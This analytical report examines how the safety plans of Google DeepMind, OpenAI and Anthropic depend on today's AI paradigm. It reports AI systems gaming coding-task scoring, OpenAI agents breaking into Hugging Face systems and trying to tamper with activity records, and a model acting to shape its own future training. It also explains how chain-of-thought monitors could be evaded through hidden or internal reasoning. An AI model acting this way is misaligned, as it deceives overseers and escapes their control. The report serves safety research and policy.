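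Suppose an initial monitor uses 1 unit of resources per case, a full review uses 1,000, and the monitor sends one case in 1,000 to full review. The average is then 2 units per case, compared with 1,000 if every case got a full review. If the monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and the full review correctly identifies 99% of those, together they catch 94%. Improving the full review would help very little, because most of the misses happen at the monitor.

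Robust training has already proved limited in practice. Pachocki writes that rewarding aligned behaviour works well on average, but its success depends heavily on which situations the training covered. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that conflicted with the values they had learned elsewhere.

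Google DeepMind adds a second line of defence that does not require the model to be aligned. The company would treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting its access, recording what it does and running it in a sandbox.

### Measures that can be ready at any time

Shah and colleagues call their approach "anytime" because they want to be able to put its measures in place quickly whenever needed. They think powerful AI may arrive by 2030, so a method that needs ten years of research could come too late. They favour methods that fit into how developers already build models, such as another stage of fine-tuning or an additional monitor.

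This leaves out slower research that might give stronger guarantees. Shah and colleagues give three examples. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of how goal-directed agents reason and choose, the science of deep learning is the study of why trained networks behave as they do, and formal methods are techniques for proving that a program meets a specification. Shah and colleagues think this research is worth investing in as a longer-term bet, but not as a leading developer's main approach.

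Researchers at the other two companies also doubt that theory will be ready in time. Bowman admitted that his approach largely gives up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". Pachocki thinks a satisfactory theory of how models generalise is unlikely to come soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

The anytime approach is sensible if advanced AI arrives soon and by today's methods, but it makes the plan depend more heavily on both conditions. A theorem about agents in general would still hold if developers abandoned the transformer, whereas a fine-tuning technique might not carry over. The science of deep learning would offer less protection than such a theorem, since much of it would lose its value if developers replaced deep learning. The omitted research would matter most if powerful AI took until 2040, because the methods would have more time to change and slow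 research would have more time to produce results.

### Training, auditing and rewinding

In *Putting up Bumpers*, on Anthropic's alignment blog, Bowman proposed a safety procedure built on today's training process. The developer starts with a base model and fine-tunes it using human preferences, AI-generated preferences and rewards for results. At several points, the developer audits the model with many methods in parallel, some of which test behaviour while others use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network.

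If an audit turns up a warning sign, such as a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims, staff search the training data and logs for the likely cause, then rewind the fine-tuning and train again. They repeat this until the warning signs stop. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they need a new plan. They also look for the cause if a serious warning sign appears after release. Anthropic had already done something similar on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found that the model exploited flaws in the scoring of coding tasks, and partly fixed this by changing the fine-tuning.

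Bowman did not expect any single check to be reliable enough. He thought half a dozen good ones would be, provided they were largely independent. Suppose there are six, and each misses 30% of dangerously misaligned models. If their failures are independent, all six miss the same model with probability

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.07%

Now suppose that one misaligned model in ten can plan without leaving any trace in its reasoning, and that this defeats four of the six checks. The overall chance of a miss becomes

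0.9 × 0.3⁶ + 0.1 × 0.3² ≈ 1%

The shared weakness makes a miss about 13 times more likely, though nine models in ten are as easy to catch as before.

Repeating the loop adds another difficulty, which Bowman called selection pressure. A developer that keeps retraining until a model passes may end up with one that is good at passing. If a fraction *a* of attempts produce an aligned model, aligned models always pass, and misaligned ones pass with probability *m*, the chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

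(1 − a)m / (a + (1 − a)m)

| | Independent checks | One shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Half of attempts produce an aligned model | 0.07% | 1% |
| One attempt in 100 does | 7% | 49% |

With the same checks, a pass can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how hard alignment is. Bowman also made this point. He thought a developer with excellent versions of all his checks might run the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that with two or three checks, even a few rounds could go wrong. The number of rounds is a clue to how hard alignment is, since a developer needs about two attempts in the top row and between 50 and 100 in the bottom row. The formula also treats each attempt as independent, but in reality staff change the training in response to the last warning, which may remove the warning sign without fixing the problem.

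Bowman wrote that his checks would not share a weakness if recent trends in model design continued. A model trying to evade them would then have to do so with little more reasoning in a forward pass (one trip through the network, which produces one token) than 2025 models could do. It would also have to tell real opportunities from staged ones. These obstacles depend on a particular kind of model, and they could disappear well before AI becomes superhuman.

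### What would survive a new architecture

Suppose developers replace the transformer with a network that still learns from data and rewards but reasons internally and keeps learning after release. The new network would still fit Google DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm, but the safety methods would fare very differently.

| Method | What it needs | With the new network |
|---|---|---|
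| Amplified oversight | A model that can explain flaws in terms people follow | Mostly survives if the network can still use language |
| Robust training | Behaviour that developers can shape with examples and rewards | Survives, but later learning may undo it |
| Monitoring of actions | Actions that pass through channels the developer controls | Survives |
| Access control and sandboxes | A system that runs on the developer's own computers | Survives |
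| Interpretability | Tools fitted to the network's internal structure | Researchers would have to rebuild many of the tools |
| Rewinding the fine-tuning | Saved copies from before the problem began | Works before release, but is harder once copies learn separately |
| Reading the chain of thought | Hard reasoning written in words | Fails |

The methods that depend least on the current paradigm work from outside the AI system. They limit the damage it can do but don't align its goals, and a sufficiently capable system might find ways around them.

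Even these methods depend on who builds the AI. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their approach to misuse assumes dangerous abilities will arise in centrally developed frontier models. They say this could fail if a dangerous system consisted of many interacting parts, each easy to reproduce. A company could put safeguards on one part, but an attacker could build a copy of that part without them. Brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes expects would make misuse even harder to prevent, since a great many groups could afford to build the whole system.

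### Why a chain of thought can be informative

Monitoring a model's chain of thought is the clearest example of a safety method that depends on the details of today's models. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to check the written reasoning of reasoning models such as o3-mini for cheating on programming tasks. This could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The monitor could be a weaker model, GPT-4o, which matters because people may one day have to oversee AI with weaker AI they trust more.

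The method works partly because of how transformers compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each token goes through them once. A written token then becomes input for the next pass, so the model can build on it. If a model has *L* layers and writes *n* tokens before its answer, the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before is roughly

L(n + 1)

A model with 100 layers can do about 100 steps in sequence without writing anything, and about 50,000 if it writes 500 tokens. To solve a problem that needs 5,000 steps in sequence, it must write at least 49 tokens. The number of layers limits how many steps the model can do before writing a token, but not how much it achieves in each step, so a better network can solve harder problems within the same 100 steps.

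In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave while working at OpenAI, Korbak (2025) gave two reasons the method works. One was this limit, and the other was that models had trouble keeping information out of their reasoning even when told to.

The method has another requirement, which is that developers do not train models on how their reasoning looks. Suppose a developer subtracts a penalty when a monitor finds the reasoning suspicious, so that the reward is

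R = T − λM

Suppose a model's reward in training is its score on the task, minus a penalty of 0.5 if a monitor objects to what it writes. An honest attempt scores 0.6 and a cheating one scores 1. Cheating openly therefore gets a reward of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for honest work, so the penalty seems to work. But cheating without writing about it gets a reward of 1, and training will favour that if the model ever happens to do it. The monitor would then stop objecting even though the model was still cheating.

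For the same reason, Shah and colleagues say they might not use monitors as a training signal. OpenAI tries to reward only the outcome of the reasoning, not the reasoning itself. According to Pachocki, the company hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from training pressure over the long term.

The rule is hard to keep, even for a company committed to it. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during reinforcement learning. It saw no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer said OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

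*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Mądry and colleagues, 2025) warned that monitoring a model's chain of thought might not remain possible. It recommended more research into the method but noted that the method, like every other known way of overseeing AI, misses some misbehaviour. The co-authors included Pachocki of OpenAI, Shah of Google DeepMind and researchers at Anthropic, so people at all three developers knew of these limits in 2025.

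### A decline without a paradigm shift

Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models' training carries over to new situations. In September 2026 he wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". Nine months earlier, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had concluded that most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor.

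One cause is that models can do more without writing. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability rises as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If L is the loss, as in the scaling curve given earlier, then

perplexity = eᴸ

Adding computation and data lowers a model's loss and, with it, perplexity. The trend that gives Shah and colleagues confidence in the current paradigm is therefore also a reason to expect monitoring models' reasoning to become less effective. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent, although they describe their measures as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

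Changes in architecture can add to the effect. In the same 2025 talk, Korbak said the most worrying possibility was probably a move from transformers to networks that do sophisticated reasoning internally. A partial move of this kind may already have happened. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends each token through some of its layers repeatedly. If a 100-layer model ran all its layers eight times, it could do 800 steps in sequence without writing anything. For a problem that needed 5,000 steps, it would have to write only six tokens, compared with 49 without looping. If the report is right, OpenAI made this change within the current paradigm, with the same chips and kinds of training.

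Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that by early September, outside safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. The 2025 paper had asked developers to measure and disclose such changes, and Constantin noted that the EU's code of practice calls for developers to report them to the EU's AI Office.

Models are also gaining more control over their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI called their poor control good news because it suggested they could not disguise their reasoning to evade a monitor. OpenAI found that control grew with a model's size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. By November, Wang and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The effect of post-training may depend on the kind used, so the March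 result no longer supports a general expectation that more of it will reduce this control.

Pachocki's remaining cause is how people use the models. Agents increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to users and other AI systems, and with instructions to software. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, found a similar decline across companies. Several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), some of them faster than the institute anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026, the abstract for the technical work). Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also described their newest models as harder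 to monitor than earlier ones, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

Bowman's checks depend on a condition about the forward pass that no longer clearly holds, because models now do considerably more without writing than they did in 2025. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 almost always considered that it might be under evaluation. This doesn't show that it could tell tests from real work, and a model that suspects a test every time can't use that suspicion to misbehave only in real work.

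Monitoring remains useful, and the institute considers it most valuable when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Recent models still have difficulty keeping something out of a chain of thought that runs to tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 also reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own activity records, their reasoning was still transparent, and that METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning itself. Monitoring seems to be losing its value first for short tasks that a model can work out internally.

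Some of the loss may be reversible. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that read a network's internal activity as well as its words. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information, which for a given prompt is

I(C; O) = H(O) − H(O | C)

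H(O) is the uncertainty about the output O before reading the chain of thought C, and H(O | C) is the uncertainty after reading it. If a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer, H(O) is 1 bit. If someone who reads its reasoning can predict either answer with 90% accuracy, H(O | C) is about 0.47 bits, so the chain of thought gives about 0.53 bits of information about the output.

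The training stage improved monitoring in all three kinds of model whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning the researchers had not degraded. The training uses no monitor, so it does not teach a model to write reasoning that a monitor will approve. It still departs from OpenAI's rule because it puts training pressure on the reasoning. A chain of thought can also predict an answer well without showing why the model gave it.

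OpenAI loses most from the decline because it made this method its main check. At Anthropic, readable reasoning helped with several of Bowman's checks, and he had already described the transparency of reasoning models as limited. Google DeepMind listed written explanations among several optional design choices, and its plan relies more on amplified oversight and on monitoring in general. But a monitor that uses little compute will pass fewer of the right cases on for full review if the reasoning no longer reveals much.

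### Goals that drift during use

Google DeepMind also left some risks out of its plan because it didn't expect models built with today's methods to pose them soon. One is goal drift. A model that reasons at length while in use could develop new concepts, and goals that rested on the old ones might change as a result. For example, a model that learned in training to protect a company's customers might, after days of reasoning about the business, start to count future buyers or other AI systems as customers too. Its safety training would then no longer apply as its developers intended, even though no one had changed its weights.

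Shah and colleagues distinguish goal drift from goal misgeneralisation, which their plan does cover. In goal misgeneralisation, a model behaves badly in a new situation because training gave it a slightly wrong goal from the start. The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident is closer to goal misgeneralisation, so the incident is not evidence of goal drift.

They gave three reasons for thinking that models could not yet reason powerfully enough while in use for their goals to drift. All three reasons look weaker in late 2026.

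- **Learning from context.** In 2020 Cotra expected AI to lag far behind people for a long time at meta-learning, which includes picking up a new skill from information in a conversation. There is indirect evidence that the gap has narrowed. By May 2026, METR's software tasks had become too easy to measure Claude Mythos Preview reliably, and long tasks of this sort require a model to use what it discovers along the way. But a model can also succeed at them with knowledge from training, so they do not isolate the skill.
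- **ARC-AGI.** This benchmark of visual puzzles tests whether a system can infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, and its designers meant it to be easy for people and hard for AI. It was already a doubtful sign of a lasting limit when the plan appeared. OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on the original version in December 2024, using a great deal of computation, and the designers released a harder version the following March.
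- **Limited reasoning in sequence.** Transformers are efficient to train because they process many tokens in parallel, at the price of a short chain of steps in each pass. Shah and colleagues thought that sufficiently powerful reasoning might therefore require a significant change in architecture. If the report about Astra is right, a developer has made at least a modest change of that kind.

A chain of thought is worth monitoring because current networks can only do a limited amount of sequential reasoning internally. A network that can reason further internally is harder to monitor and also closer to the kind of reasoning in which goals might drift. Google DeepMind could therefore lose a reason for postponing work on goal drift and a way of noticing it at the same time.

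None of this shows that models' goals drift. Shah and colleagues asked for continued checks on meta-learning so the company would notice when the risk became plausible, and the changes since 2025 are a good reason to study that risk now. If developers adopt continual learning, it would add a more direct route to goal drift, because the models' weights would change as well.

### Editing weights and superintelligence

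The plan covers AI that does the same kinds of AI research as people, and the danger that a misaligned model sabotages that research. It leaves out systems that edit their own weights. Much of the progress since then has been as expected, with agents writing code and running experiments under human direction.

The boundary has become less clear because a model can influence future weights without editing any. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* reports that during reinforcement learning, a model sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it asked OpenAI to exclude its output from training or give the attempt a negative reward. Several of these examples look well meant, but a model with bad aims could use the same understanding to protect them. OpenAI noticed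 the behaviour in the model's written reasoning, which is another reason to worry about losing access to that reasoning.

Superintelligence is the broadest risk that Google DeepMind deferred. Shah and colleagues use the word in Nick Bostrom's sense, to mean general intelligence like a human's but taken to an unimaginable degree. They expect it would bring abilities nobody has thought of and would learn from context well enough to produce new concepts. No AI system in late 2026 fits that description. However, Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and that AI can become very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it doesn't surpass them all. Deferring the risk until AI meets Bostrom's definition could therefore mean addressing it too late.

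Shah and colleagues expect automated researchers to arrive before superintelligence and to do much of the work of making it safe. In this process, which they call bootstrapping, each aligned system helps to align the next, and does it better than people could. Bootstrapping requires a model that tries to do the work well. Sandboxes and access controls are the methods most likely to survive a change of architecture, but they are the least useful for bootstrapping. Although they can stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, they cannot make it do good research, and people may be unable to tell when its research is bad.

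## What the plans say they will do if the paradigm changes

In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues describe what would follow if their assumption about today's methods proved wrong. OpenAI and Bowman of Anthropic discuss this possibility more briefly. All of them expect to revise their plans as they learn more, but they don't say how they would decide that a new kind of AI requires a revision.

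### A stall and a replacement

Shah and colleagues distinguish two ways paradigm continuation could fail. If progress slows drastically before AI can do severe harm, much of their research loses its relevance, but the approach fails "relatively gracefully" because there is less danger to guard against. If a new paradigm takes over, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate, and they "will need to fundamentally reconsider" the approach. They give the same answer if approximate continuity fails, since a shift large enough to change how AI progresses would already have forced them to reconsider it.

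The argument about a stall holds only if the stall comes early enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that the Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. If progress stopped at that level, people could still misuse existing models, so developers would still need safeguards. A long stall could also end with a new paradigm, and by then developers might have cut back their safety research.

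Shah and colleagues say they must be ready to revise their approach if evidence goes against the assumption that the current paradigm will continue. They don't specify what evidence would be enough, or give a procedure for revising the plan if the paradigm is replaced. They also expect to foresee the risks they have deferred before those risks arise, provided that safety research speeds up along with other AI research. That expectation relies on approximate continuity, the assumption that AI capabilities will improve without large, sudden jumps, so it is least secure just after a paradigm shift.

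They do name one skill to watch, learning from context, as a sign that goal drift is becoming plausible. This is an early-warning measure, and similar measures for the other features of current models would provide much of a contingency plan.

### Provisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is cautious about carrying lessons from one training method to the next, and it warns against assuming "alignment by default" from current training. Its Preparedness Framework has revision "as a built-in principle" so that the company doesn't keep using obsolete safety approaches. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI says it might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. These steps would suit AI of almost any design.

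OpenAI doesn't say who would judge a safety approach obsolete, or on what evidence. Its record with reasoning models suggests that revision can be slow. It published a framework adapted to them in April 2025, seven months after it released its first reasoning model and nearly two years after its first convincing internal results.

In *The Checklist*, Bowman mentions a paradigm shift mainly as something Anthropic must not miss. He does not discuss how one would affect the company's safety methods, but some of his other recommendations would help. He wanted Anthropic to keep a small set of detailed draft safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and to update them often. These were meant to cover a reasonable range of situations, so one of them could deal with AI built in a new way. He also wanted Anthropic to prepare for a pause, which its policy at the time required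 if the company could not fully and demonstrably mitigate a model's risks.

In his remarks on secrecy, Bowman pointed out that staff who leave a company will remember a research finding that fits into a few sentences. The central idea of a new paradigm might be that short, so a developer that discovered one could not count on keeping its lead while it worked out how to make the new AI safe.

*Putting up Bumpers* gives the most direct instruction to change course. It says that if retraining keeps failing in consistent ways, developers should "change plans" and explain as well as they can why alignment looks intractable. It also says they should not simply retrain if a warning sign casts doubt on the checks themselves. Bowman thought developers could use ordinary tests of ability, deliberate attempts to defeat the checks, and warning signs in earlier models to tell when models had become too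 capable for the approach.

All these signs depend on high ability or a visible failure, and a model built in a new way might show neither. It could pass every check because the checks no longer measured what they used to, and its developer would have no reason to change plans.

### What a usable plan needs

A usable contingency plan needs a sign to watch for, a threshold for acting on it, someone responsible, an action prepared in advance, and enough time to carry it out. The rule for security alerts that OpenAI described in August 2026 has all five. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert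 is false.

The rule specifies in advance that work stops when nobody is sure. Its overhead is also known, since monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation OpenAI uses to run the models it monitors. The provisions for a new paradigm are much less complete.

| Provision | Sign | Threshold | Who is responsible | Prepared action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security alerts | Likely breach of a critical boundary | Teams cannot rule it out | Safety, security and research teams | Pause the activity | 30 minutes |
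| Shah and colleagues, new paradigm | Evidence against the assumption; better learning from context, for goal drift | None | Not named | Reconsider the approach | None set aside |
| OpenAI, 2025 principles | Safety approaches become obsolete | None | Not named | Revise the framework; restrict access if risks are unacceptable | None set aside |
| Bowman, *The Checklist* | None specific to a new paradigm | Risks that safeguards cannot mitigate | Responsible Scaling Officer, under Anthropic's policy | Pause, under the policy of the time | As long as the pause lasts |
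| *Putting up Bumpers* | Retraining fails repeatedly in the same way | Left to expert judgement | Not named | Change plans and explain why | Depends on competitors and regulators |

Bowman proposed the "LeCun Test" for Anthropic's safety policy, and it also suits contingency plans. In the test, another company adopts the policy and puts someone in charge who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense. A well-written policy should still make that company behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious. A promise to reconsider one's approach fails the test, because the sceptic could reconsider, change nothing and still have kept the promise.

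Time may be the hardest element to supply. Suppose that getting from the first impressive results to very powerful AI takes *W* person-years of research, that *n* people do the work, and that a developer takes *d* years to notice. The time left to respond is

W/n − d

Byrnes's upper estimate for brain-like AI was 30 person-years, which would take a team of 50 about seven months. A developer that found out from a review held every six months might have little more than a month left. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that the work divides neatly among the researchers. But it also assumes that the researchers are human, and automated ones could work much faster.

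### What developers could arrange in advance

Shah and colleagues have a good argument against planning in detail, based on what they call an "evidence dilemma". Developers cannot wait for severe harm before they act, but measures designed on little evidence may turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. Safeguards for an ability are much easier to design once people know how it will arise. In 2015, for example, nobody could have written useful instructions for monitoring a chain of thought. Bowman similarly warned that putting too much detail in a policy early on could commit Anthropic to "needless costly busywork".

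This argument is much stronger against designing safeguards in advance than against deciding in advance when to pause for a review. A developer already knows which features of its current models its safety case relies on. These may include the model doing its hard reasoning in words, its weights staying fixed after release, or the developer being able to restore an earlier copy. The developer could list these features and require a named official to review the safety case before any large training run that would remove one of them. To write that rule, the developer would only need to understand its current AI.

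Anthropic has already limited one risk assessment to a defined range of models. In a 2025 pilot report, it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's review, Anthropic extended this conclusion to future models only "within a specified scope of applicability". A model outside that scope would need a new argument. If a developer defined such a scope by training method and architecture as well as by ability, models from a new paradigm would automatically fall outside it.

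A rule of this kind would produce false alarms, because developers change their models constantly. The reported use of looped layers in Astra would have been enough to start a review, which would have been reasonable because looping affects how much of a model's reasoning people can read. But Bowman was right that a clearly unwarranted pause would be very costly and would damage a company's credibility. A short review is therefore a better first response than an automatic pause. The company could still pause if the review found that the old safety case no longer held.

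Developers could also decide now how they would test the first small models of a new kind. Bowman wanted researchers who know every check to build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past all of them. A developer could repeat that exercise whenever its methods change, before it trains a large model. It could also reserve some staff and computing power for research that depends less on architecture, including the theoretical work that Google DeepMind considers a longer-term bet. These steps would not guarantee safety under a new paradigm, but they would shorten the delay in the calculation above.

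### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can pause without understanding what it has built, so commitments to pause are unusually useful if the paradigm changes, although developers wrote them with dangerous abilities in mind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in its first scaling policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

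On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. It described the problem as one of collective action. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

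The old promise was also less firm than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone who had pushed for the change, has the same title as the announcement. It notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It holds Anthropic responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

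Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models. In the February version, this term meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
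- **All relevant competitors are careful.** If every rival with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

A new paradigm could easily create a situation that fits neither. If a secretive rival might have the same idea, Anthropic could not be sure of its lead. If a careless rival got there first, Anthropic would have neither a lead nor careful competitors, and the policy would not require it to wait. This is arguably the most dangerous case, but it is also where Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is strongest, because a pause would not stop the rival.

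In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. By July, its policy stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the commitments do not cover. These statements leave room for a sensible response to a new paradigm, but an outsider could not tell whether the company had broken them.

Other parts of the policy are better suited to an unexpected change. A Responsible Scaling Officer uses judgement to interpret the policy and approves decisions about development. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' AI poses similar risks, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, must explicitly approve the Risk Report. So someone could decide to stop, but there is no rule for when a new training method should make them consider it.

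### OpenAI's slowdown in 2026

OpenAI showed in the summer of 2026 that a developer can slow down without promising to in advance. After its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. In mid-August, after a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL), it was still holding back its largest planned RL run while it used smaller runs to gather evidence that its alignment methods worked.

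These measures were burdensome, and starting small is close to what a developer should do with an unfamiliar kind of AI. But OpenAI acted after a security breach and a worrying test result, both hard to ignore, and a paradigm shift may not come with such clear warning signs. Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The company concluded that its current framework was too narrow and said it would revise it.

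On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Unlike Anthropic, he made no exception for what competitors might do. He gave no threshold, did not say who would decide, and did not mention a change of paradigm as a possible reason. He wanted company frameworks to become mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime.

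Withholding might be difficult. Pachocki wrote in the same essay that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he did not think greatly accelerating the field was the right collective choice. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported talk of a "generational leap". The release did not contradict the hold, which applied to a future training run. Still, people under strong pressure to continue will decide what "as needed" means, and OpenAI has not set out the terms on which outsiders could question their decision.

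### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic now relies on its regular Risk Reports, and on outsiders who check them, to show whether its safety case still holds. The August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that Anthropic's current models are unlikely to be severely misaligned in a way the company has failed to notice. It also argues that the particular training processes Anthropic used were unlikely to have produced such a problem. Both arguments would be much weaker if Anthropic began building models differently. The report acknowledges that approximate continuity could fail, listing among its limitations that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

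*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examines this part of the case. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

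This is especially worrying for a paradigm shift, because a more powerful new method would first remove the reassurance that comes from models' limited ability. If the method also made experience with older models less relevant, Anthropic would have to rely on safeguards that METR already considered weak and on tests that might not detect the change.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. An outside reviewer could therefore publish strong criticism, which helps stop a company from persuading itself that an old safety case still applies.

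A second review shows that even a written threshold can leave room for doubt. In November, with much greater access to private data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In February, Anthropic had written that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. A threshold for a new paradigm would need to be easier to check than whether AI has doubled the pace of research, which has to be estimated. One example is whether a model's weights change after release, which is a matter of fact.

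### Triggers in the frameworks and the law

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2026 rules depend mainly on what a model can do. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If a developer replaced a model with one that scored the same on every test but kept learning after release, it would be much harder to show that the new model was safe, but a rule based on gains in ability might not require a fresh assessment. Anthropic would have to cover such a model, if public, in its next regular Risk Report, which could be up to six months away.

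OpenAI's 2023 framework came closer to what is needed, because it required new tests whenever there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". Under the 2025 rules, a breakthrough would usually lead to tests too, but possibly only after the company had used the new method internally for some time.

Governments have built on the companies' frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The closest thing to a rule about paradigm change is in the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three developers have signed. Signatories commit to reassessing their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. One example the code gives is a material change in how a company develops its models, if the company can reasonably foresee that the change would make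 the risks unacceptable. This means a developer has to recognise the danger before a change in its methods obliges it to reassess early.
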